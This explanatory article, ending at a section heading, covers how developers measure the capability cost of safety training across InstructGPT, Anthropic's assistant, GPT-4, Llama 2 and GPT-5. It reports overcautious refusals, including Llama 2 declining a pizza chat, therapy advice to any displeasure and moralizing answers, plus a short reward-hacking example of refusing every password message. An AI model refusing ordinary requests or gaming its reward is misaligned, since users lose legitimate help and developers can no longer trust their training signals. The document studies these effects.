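# How AI developers report the capability cost of safety-motivated training

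## What a capability cost is and what it is measured against

The alignment tax is the capability, computing power or time that a developer gives up to make an AI model safer. Some researchers call it the safety tax; *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives both names for the case where safety training makes a model less helpful. Developers of large language models have published figures for it since 2022, when OpenAI reported that the scores of InstructGPT, an early assistant, had fallen on some standard tests. Each figure is the difference between two models' scores, so its meaning depends on which models the developer compared.

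OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (10 March 2026) illustrates the difficulty in a table headed "No capability regressions". The table covers GPT-5-Mini, a small model that OpenAI trained further to follow the instruction hierarchy. Under this rule, a model gives priority to OpenAI's own instructions, then to those of the company that built the application, then to the user's, and finally to any text that a tool returns.

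| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that look forbidden (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden (TensorTrust) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win-rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

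The heading fits the first four rows, but in the last two the model lost five and six points. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the source of the table, describes the results more carefully, as "minimal capability regression", and reports slight losses on these two measures. The win-rate is based on a private set of economically valuable questions that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, so it is arguably closer to what customers notice than a mathematics contest is.

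Where scores held steady, they did so relative to GPT-5-Mini, and OpenAI already trains its models to follow the hierarchy. The table therefore measures the capability cost of the extra training but omits any from earlier training. Guo and colleagues also mixed a small set of capability-focused tasks, such as tool use and writing, into the extra training to prevent losses. To isolate the capability cost of the safety tasks, OpenAI would have needed a third model, GPT-5-Mini with the same amount of extra training on the capability tasks alone.

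### How developers train and score a model

In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In one part of post-training, the model learns from written examples of good answers. In another part, called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function grades them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely.

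Much of this reinforcement learning now uses agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps with tools, such as reading files, editing a program and running it. The grader then checks the outcome, for instance whether the program passes its tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. This can also happen in safety training. If the reward depends only on not revealing a password, a model can score perfectly by refusing every message that mentions one. Guo and colleagues added tasks in which such a refusal counts as a failure.

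A safety-motivated choice can enter at any of these points. The developer may remove documents on weapons from the pretraining data, change what the reward function rewards, or drop a group of training tasks that taught the model unwanted behavior. Any visible effect on capability then appears in benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks solved. Developers publish these scores in announcements and in system cards, the reports on testing, safety and limits that accompany a new model.

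### The definition and its missing term

For a single benchmark the cost is easy to write down:

alignment tax = score of the unconstrained model − score of the constrained model

The unconstrained model is the one the same training would have produced without the safety choice. The tax is positive if the safety choice lowered the score and negative if it raised it. If GPT-5-Mini counts as the unconstrained model, the tax in OpenAI's table is 0.71 − 0.66 = 0.05 on chat win-rate and −0.01 on AIME.

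*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction but puts the pretrained model in the first term. Its experiments apply safety training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, open models that their developers had already post-trained, so the measurements use a different baseline from the formula.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, objects that researchers use "alignment tax" informally to mean the difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment, and proposes a definition that doesn't use benchmarks. The definition treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activity. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. A rate of 0 means that the safety direction is at right angles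 to the capability directions, so a developer can improve safety without losing capability. A rate of 1 means that the safety direction lies entirely within the capability space. Because the rate is a square, it has no sign, so a rate of 1 is compatible with safety and capability rising together or with one rising at the other's expense. The theory also assumes that models encode safety and capabilities as straight directions, and Young presents its fit with earlier experiments only as an illustration. The theory may help explain why performance drops more on some tasks than others, but it does not provide the score needed to calculate a before-and-after difference.

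Developers rarely have a score for an otherwise identical model trained without the safety choice, because a second full training run would cost about as much as the first and produce a model that nobody intends to release. Safety training is also often hard to separate from the rest of training. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning teaches its models to think before they answer, and that this reasoning lets them follow its safety policies. To make a version of GPT-5.6 without the safety training, a developer would first have to decide how much of the reasoning training to remove.

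### Five substitutes for the unconstrained model

In practice developers compare against some other model, or against the same model in another form. Five such baselines recur in their reports.

The oldest baseline is the pretrained model, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Comparing against it mixes the cost of safety training with the other effects of post-training. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a post written while he was at OpenAI, reports that human evaluators on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples to imitate. A gain that large in following instructions can hide a loss caused by the safety part of the training.

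An ablation comes closest to the definition, since the developer trains models that differ in one ingredient. Anthropic filtered harmful material out of pretraining data, trained models from scratch on the remainder and found no significant drop on standard benchmarks. But the models were of medium size, so the reader has to assume that the cost would be the same in a large released model. Some ablations also lack an unconstrained arm. When Guo and colleagues removed the tasks that penalize needless refusals, average safety rose from 0.957 to 0.974 and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613. This is good evidence that the cost depends on the recipe, but every variant was still trained on at least two kinds of instruction-conflict task, so the experiment cannot measure the cost of the training as a whole.

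Developers also build "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the released model would refuse. They do so mainly to find out what a model could do if misused, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists such versions among the set-ups for dangerous-capability tests. Comparing the released model with a helpful-only version measures the cost of learning to refuse, not the cost of all safety-motivated choices, because the two normally share the same pretraining data, including any gaps in it. The helpful-only version may also differ from the model as it was before it learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues obtained an "anti-refusal" GPT-5 for their attack experiments by further training that removed its guardrails, and that training could itself have changed its scores.

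Announcements most often compare a new model with the previous release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise presents the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. Such a comparison combines any capability lost to safety measures with gains from all other changes. If better data and more computing power added eight points and a safety choice took away three, the reported gain would be five. The older model's score can also change between reports. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its comparison values come from recent snapshots of earlier models and may differ slightly from those in previous cards.

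Last, a developer can test the same weights (the trained parameters) with safeguards switched off or loosened. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 with stricter safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding outside checks to GPT-5-Mini, including a second pass that rewrites answers, and saw a slight drop in average capability. Because both scores come from the same weights, this is the most exact of the five comparisons. But it measures only the capability cost of the safeguards, since any loss from training affects both scores and cancels out.

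### From lost points to compute and time

A loss of three points may be trivial on one benchmark and serious on another. Leike addressed this by separating three taxes and proposing a common unit for one of them. A performance tax is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, and he thought most of it did not depend on model size. The delay before deployment was about nine months for GPT-3, but by the end of 2022 he estimated it at three months because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

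Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it answers, to get back to the old score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. For example, if the aligned model reaches the old score only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one (best-of-2), it uses twice the computing power and the tax is 100%. In Leike's second example, the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and he puts the tax at 40%. By his own definition it should be 30%, because nine tenths of the tasks use the usual amount of computing power and one tenth use four times as much, which comes to 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the original total.

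The conversion lets a business weigh the loss. Customers can switch easily between competing models, so Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He was much less worried about the tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If that work would cost 1% of a new model's budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

The method requires scores for both models at several levels of computing power. OpenAI now publishes part of this data in the GPT-5.6 card, which plots performance against reasoning effort (the amount of thinking the model does on a problem) instead of giving a single score. However, no amount of extra computing power can make up for some losses. For example, a model that never saw certain facts in pretraining is unlikely to recover them by thinking for longer.

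### The error in a difference between two scores

All of these comparisons also carry chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, the typical size of the chance error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and for the difference between two independently measured scores it is

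SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or about 3.9 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of √(3.9² + 3.9²), or about 5.5 points. A 95% confidence interval for that difference extends 1.96 standard errors, or nearly 11 points, in each direction, so a test of this size cannot distinguish a loss of two or three points from no loss at all.

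Developers can measure the difference between two models more precisely when both answer the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both, and comparing the results question by question removes that shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the 5.5 points in the example shrink to 3.9. This calculation requires the result on each question, or at least the correlation, and a table of averages contains neither.

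The error can also be larger than the formulas suggest. Answers to several questions about the same passage are not independent, and on DROP, a reading test built that way, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The formulas also leave out chance in training, and two runs of the same recipe will generally produce models with somewhat different scores.

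OpenAI's table for GPT-5-Mini has no standard errors. If the scores are independent, the fall in chat win-rate from 0.71 to 0.66 would be statistically significant at the 5% level if each rate was calculated from more than about 660 questions. The one-point gain on AIME, a contest with thirty questions a year, would need about 4,700 questions to be significant at the same level.

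## InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and GPT-4: comparison with the pretrained model

The first developers to study how alignment training affects capability compared the finished assistant with the pretrained model it started from. OpenAI reported a loss of capability for InstructGPT in March 2022, Anthropic reported a gain for large models a month later with its own assistant, and OpenAI reported no change for GPT-4 in 2023. All three models are long out of date, but developers still use parts of the method, and the results are still used in arguments about whether making a model safer has to reduce its capability at all.

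### The benchmarks that fell after InstructGPT's training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) used the scores to adjust the language model's weights. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

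Scores then fell on four public benchmarks: SQuAD v2 and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene), and a 2015 French-to-English translation test. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. The last column shows the repaired version, PPO-ptx, which Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT.

| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | PPO-ptx |
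|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | no | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (word overlap) | no | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (word overlap) | yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (word overlap) | no | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (word overlap) | yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | no | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
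| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Some of the loss is probably due to format. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". Because the score measures word overlap, an assistant that replies correctly in a full sentence gets only about half marks. Adding solved examples to the prompt, which show the model what form the answer should take, reduced the loss on DROP from 14 points to 7. The examples barely helped on translation, so format is unlikely to explain all of the loss there.

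Reinforcement learning caused only part of the decline. A version trained only to imitate the written answers scored 15.8 on DROP without examples, 12 points below GPT-3. It did much better than the RLHF model on SQuAD v2 (57.7) and translation (36.9), so most of the decline on those two tests seems to have come from reinforcement learning. This split is approximate because the RLHF models started from a slightly different imitation model.

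The capability loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax" in 2022 came mainly from training InstructGPT to follow instructions in the way its contractors liked. Very little of it came from teaching the model restraint. The contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues left teaching the model to refuse for later work. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave tips.

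### How PPO-ptx recovered the scores

The repair mixes ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The training maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's grade. π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The text z comes from GPT-3's original pretraining data. Each update works as follows:

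1. The model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model grades the answers.
2. The program subtracts a penalty for drift, known as the KL penalty. The penalty grows as the current model comes to favor its answers more strongly than the starting model did, and β sets its strength.
3. The program works out which small change to the weights would raise the penalized grade.
4. It also draws random pretraining texts, eight for every graded answer, and works out which change would make the model better at predicting them.
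5. It multiplies this second change by γ, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 27.8, adds the two together and applies the sum.

Without examples in the prompt, the mixing recovered 78% of the loss on SQuAD v2, 69% on translation and only 15% on DROP, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. With examples, it recovered all of the loss on SQuAD v2 and about three quarters on DROP and translation. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before, although the larger models trained with the mixing did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

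A simpler remedy would have been to raise β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining texts. Even at 100 times the usual β, scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. Measuring drift from GPT-3 instead of from the starting model gave similar results.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concludes that the pretraining data itself is critical, and the formula suggests why. The drift penalty is computed only on the answers that the model writes to customers' prompts. About 57% of those prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, only about 18% were for classification or question answering, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. The penalty therefore does little to protect reading comprehension, and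 even less to protect French. It also discourages every change to the answers, including those that raise the reward. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of material, and the γ term directly rewards the model for still predicting that text well.

Mixing in pretraining texts did not fully restore the model's performance. On DROP without examples, it stayed 12 points below GPT-3, a gap too large to be explained by chance in a test of more than 9,500 questions. When OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, its SQuAD v2 and DROP scores fell slightly below GPT-3's again. Mixing in the texts also doubled the training time, so OpenAI recovered part of the lost points by using more computing power. Even so, the final training of the 175-billion-parameter model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues also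 warn that the mixed-in text may bring back undesirable behavior if the pretraining data contains it.

OpenAI has kept the general idea. In 2026, it included capability tasks in GPT-5-Mini's extra training for the same purpose as the pretraining text here.

### Anthropic's small and large models

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic trained its assistant to avoid harm from the start. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and picked the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets, then used it to train assistants in a range of sizes up to 52 billion parameters.

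Bai and colleagues compared each assistant with its own pretrained model on seven tests and averaged the results. The tests were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (also science), HellaSwag, Lambada (guessing the last word of a passage) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). They ran the tests with and without solved examples in the prompt.

Bai and colleagues report severe alignment taxes in small models. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on prompts without examples and performed the same on prompts with examples. These large assistants beat their pretrained versions on every test except TriviaQA. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models already trained on code.

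A pretrained model given only a question may not treat it as something to answer, but adding solved examples to the prompt makes the task clear. If the assistant outperforms the pretrained model without examples but not with them, the most likely explanation is that RLHF taught it to recognize what someone was asking for and added little knowledge or reasoning ability.

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less when they learn something new, which would explain why the alignment tax disappears as models grow. OpenAI's results don't fit this well. When InstructGPT was trained without the pretraining mix and tested without examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered its SQuAD v2 score by 7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11 points at 6 billion and 21 points at 175 billion. On DROP, the losses were 3, 8 and 14 points. Even on HellaSwag, which both companies used, the score of OpenAI's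 largest model fell by 4 points.

So the training recipe must matter as well as the model's size, and so must the choice of tests. Most of Anthropic's seven tests are multiple-choice. OpenAI's heavy losses came on tests where the model has to write out the answer, which is also the usual form of TriviaQA, the one exception in Anthropic's list. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives, which makes rigidly formatted tests hard to apply.

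Bai and colleagues describe a loss of helpfulness that didn't appear in the benchmark average. At an earlier stage of the project, many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. An assistant with this fault could still do well on school science questions. Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. Refusing is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness, while helping is hard. Because crowdworkers had marked only the more harmful answers, the model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

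### GPT-4's exam average and its calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained and post-trained models on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

A difference of 0.3 points is far too small to call a gain. If the averages came from one pool of independent questions, it would take about 165,000 questions for this difference to be significant at the 5% level. The prompts also contained solved questions with explanations, which gave the pretrained model the same help that closed the gap in Anthropic's tests. The comparison leaves out essays and other free-response questions, where a model that only continues text would probably have struggled most.

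On the same kind of question, though, post-training changed something else a great deal. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every level of confidence c

When a calibrated model gives answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. To test GPT-4's calibration, OpenAI recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the options A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU, grouped these probabilities into bins, and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

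An exam average does not show this, because it counts only which options the model picks, not how confident it is. Suppose two models each get 74 of 100 questions right, but one is 74% confident in every answer and the other is 95% confident. A business that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human checker would catch all 26 of the first model's errors and none of the second's.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, but post-training improved its score substantially. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained any of the test's questions. Post-training left exam scores flat, made the model's confidence less reliable and made its answers more truthful. A reader who saw only the exam average would conclude that post-training had changed nothing, and averages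 in many later reports can mislead in the same way.

OpenAI compared the model before and after the whole of post-training, so the loss of calibration can't be attributed specifically to safety training. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on answers that earn a high reward, whatever the reward is for, so training for helpfulness alone might have had the same effect.

GPT-4's training also pursued the two aims together. OpenAI had GPT-4 sort answers by a written rubric, with categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. The training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering a separate set of harmless ones. An early version had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, but a later one warned about smoking and then listed places to buy them. OpenAI used the same kind of safeguard against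 excessive refusal for GPT-5-Mini in 2026.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

Bai and colleagues describe the gains in their larger models as "alignment bonuses". Some alignment researchers have gone further and argued that a safety technique can have a negative alignment tax, meaning that the model ends up more capable than it would have been without the technique. RLHF is their standard example. Contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Post-trained GPT-4 is safer and far more useful than the pretrained version.

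Ouyang and colleagues feared that a high alignment tax would push people toward unaligned models that perform better. If the tax is negative, competition gives even a company with no interest in safety a reason to adopt the technique. Bai and colleagues similarly saw little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

Critics reply that RLHF teaches two things at once, to help and to hold back, and that the gain may come entirely from the first. Write P for the pretrained model's score, H for the score after training on helpfulness alone and HH for the score after training on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Then

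HH − P = (H − P) − (H − HH)

A comparison with the pretrained model measures the left side, and the last bracket is the capability lost to restraint. If P is 60, H is 70 and HH is 66, the published result is a gain of 6 points, which doesn't show the 4 points lost. On this view, the assistant would have been even more capable if crowdworkers had been told to reward only helpful answers.

There is decent evidence that the last bracket isn't always zero. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two aims did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the aims conflict in the data itself. Users see this conflict in the reflexive advice to seek therapy and the refusal about cigarettes. But these examples show reduced everyday helpfulness, and restraint may barely reduce performance on questions about science or history that nobody would refuse. H − P isn't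 certain to be positive either, since InstructGPT had almost no training in restraint and still got worse at reading and translation.

Another objection is partly about how the terms are defined. An assistant that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so when contractors prefer one that follows them, the same improvement counts as both alignment and capability. Some critics add that even a technique that raises capability carries an alignment tax if spending the money elsewhere would have raised it more. The 2022 evidence points the other way. RLHF did more for InstructGPT's users than a hundredfold increase in model size, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, though Ouyang and colleagues limit that claim to their own customers' tasks.

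To settle the main dispute, a developer would have to measure purely helpful (H) and helpful-and-harmless (HH) models on the same benchmarks. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had both kinds. They compared them on crowdworkers' ratings and found the H models far easier to provoke into harmful answers, but their average over seven benchmarks compares the HH models with the pretrained ones. Anthropic used both kinds again in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where it tried to make H models harmless and included HH models for comparison.

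Both sides can be right about the large models of 2022, since the alignment tax can be negative relative to the pretrained model and positive relative to a helpful-only one. The argument from incentives, however, needs the second comparison. Companies had a commercial reason to choose InstructGPT over GPT-3, but these results give them no such reason to choose an assistant that refuses some requests over an equally helpful one that doesn't. The second comparison requires experiments that vary only the safety training, as later ones on Llama 2, GPT-5 and o3 did.

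## Llama 2, GPT-5 and o3: comparisons in which only the safety training changes

In 2023 Meta trained several versions of Llama 2 that differed only in their amount of safety data, including one with none. OpenAI ran a similar experiment in 2025 on the safety training it used in GPT-5, but compared it with another kind of safety training. OpenAI has also trained o3 and its successor to deceive less, which could make them give up on more tasks.

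### Six amounts of safety data in Llama 2

Meta built the assistant Llama 2-Chat from its pretrained Llama 2 models. Its annotators compared pairs of answers, some for helpfulness and others for safety. Because the two aims sometimes conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. *Llama 2* (2023) gives examples of the conflict. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

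For the experiment, Meta trained six variants from the pretrained model. Each received the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety samples. Safety data therefore made up at most a tenth of the mix. Each variant answered a set of prompts about ordinary tasks and a set written to provoke unsafe responses, and the two reward models scored the answers.

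Safety scores rose sharply as Meta added safety data, and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed flat, which Meta attributed to the model already having plenty of helpfulness data. Meta had seen the same pattern in two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with provocative prompts in its reinforcement learning and one without.

This comparison is close to the definition of the alignment tax, because the variant with no safety data can stand in for the unconstrained model. Meta had also left toxic text in the pretraining data, so safety filtering had not already removed much knowledge from all the variants. But Meta added the safety samples on top of the helpfulness samples. A developer with a fixed budget for annotation or training would have to replace some helpfulness data with safety data, and this experiment does not measure any resulting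 loss of capability.

### How Meta's reward model scored helpfulness

The flat score came from Meta's own helpfulness reward model, which measured helpfulness only roughly. Given two answers to a helpfulness prompt, it scored the annotators' preferred answer higher 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where the annotators found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference.

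Random errors of this kind largely cancel in an average over thousands of prompts. Meta also found that the average score rose in line with ratings from human reviewers. A consistent bias would not cancel, however, and the helpfulness model may have scored overcautious answers too highly because Meta had trained it partly on safety comparisons. On those comparisons, it matched annotators' choices almost as often as the dedicated safety model did (62.8% against 64.5%).

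It was certainly not lenient toward all of them. Meta published the helpfulness scores for a few harmless prompts at each level of safety data:

| Harmless prompt | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A role-played chat about pizza | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Jokes for a comedy roast | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| The taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

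The pizza prompt called pineapple topping "an abomination", and the model trained on all the safety data objected to that word and declined the invitation to go for a slice. The loss was more gradual with the roast jokes. As the safety data increased, the model first wrote insults, then added warnings, and finally suggested wordplay instead. The dessert is a less clear case because the variant with 1% of the safety data described a stir-fry with Sichuan pepper, so the variants with more safety data were withholding an answer that was already wrong.

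Meta chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it was. The experiment's measures also all come from chat. Meta didn't report mathematics or programming scores for the six variants, so the flat line applies only to helpfulness in conversation.

### Counting false refusals

Meta's researchers noticed the extra caution while talking to the models, then counted false refusals, which they defined as refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. Refusals that reflect a model's real limits, such as being unable to join a video call, don't count. The researchers trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on responses to the ordinary helpfulness prompts and to 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. One borderline prompt asks for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy.

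As Meta added safety data, false refusals on ordinary prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one to eight in roughly 16,000 prompts. On borderline prompts, the rate rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to 57. This 12-point rise is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

These counts help explain the flat average. The pizza prompt came from the ordinary set, and its score fell by 0.77 between the variants with 50% and 100% of the safety data. If each of the seven extra refusals cost 0.8 points, the mean over 16,000 prompts would fall by

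7 × 0.8 / 16,000 = 0.00035

The change is too small to show up on a graph of mean scores. The loss in capability is also small, at least for users whose requests resemble the ordinary set. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which users to count.

The rate rose with the amount of safety data, so the lowest figure, 15%, presumably belongs to the variant trained without any. Either the helpfulness data had already taught the model to refuse some requests, or the classifier mistook other answers for refusals. In either case, the added safety data accounts for 12 of the 27 percentage points. A developer that published only the final 27% would overstate how much the safety data increased refusals, while publishing only the 0.05% would hide most of the increase.

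For a given group of users, the overall rate depends on how many of their requests are borderline. If b is that share, then

overall false-refusal rate = b × (borderline rate) + (1 − b) × (ordinary rate)

If 1% of requests are borderline, Llama 2 trained on all of its safety data would have an overall false-refusal rate of about 0.3% (0.01 × 27% + 0.99 × 0.05%). At a computer-security company, 20% of requests might be borderline, since its staff write about attacks all day. The same model's false-refusal rate there would be about 5.4%, roughly seventeen times as high.

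Developers have since made false refusal a standard measure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) plots it against the rate of unsafe answers for different mixtures of training data. Meta found that its model with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than the one with 70 billion to reach comparable safety, and that balancing the two rates was harder in the smaller model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports a score called "not_overrefuse", the share of harmless requests that the model complies with. On OpenAI's standard set, o1 scored 0.93 and the older GPT-4o 0.91. The card also uses XSTest, a set that includes questions such as how to "kill a Python process", meaning to stop a running program. False refusal persists in small models such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which refuses a harmless XSTest request in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*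 (2026).

OpenAI's 0.93 and Meta's 27% are not comparable, because each company chose its own prompts and grader. The measure also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Meta ran into this problem with context distillation, another safety technique, in which the model answers with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in its prompt, and then trains on those answers with the instruction removed. On harmless prompts this produced more false refusals, but it also produced vague answers, which a count of refusals would miss. Asked whether the Republican Party's elephant stands for being fat and lazy, a model without the technique explained that the symbol came from a nineteenth-century cartoon. With the technique, it lectured the user about stereotypes and left the cartoon out. Meta limited the damage by using the technique only on provocative prompts,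 and only where the safety reward model scored the new answer higher.

### GPT-5's reward for the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI had mostly trained its earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. This worked well on openly malicious requests, but whether a model complied could depend heavily on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that o3 fully answered a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge when it was phrased as an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the request began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

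In their alternative, safe-completion training, the researchers judge what the answer contains. In the first of two stages, a reasoning model answers prompts that include OpenAI's safety policy. The researchers discard unsafe answers and train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompts. These examples teach the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

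The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model gives the answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another gives it a helpfulness score h on the same range. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

If a user asks a question that could serve a good or a bad purpose, full instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, which also earns 0.1. General guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so training favors it. If OpenAI added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a completely unsafe answer with h = 1 would earn as much as a completely safe but useless one.

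In this formula, an answer is directly helpful if it does what the user asked. It is indirectly helpful if it serves the user's wider interests, for instance by explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. An answer can therefore have a high h without doing what the user asked.

OpenAI also changed the policy that defines a safe answer. Under the old rule on wrongdoing, the model had to refuse to give anything close to advice or instructions. The new rule prohibits answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. *ALTSTEER* (2026) groups this approach with other research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

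### The controlled comparison with refusal training

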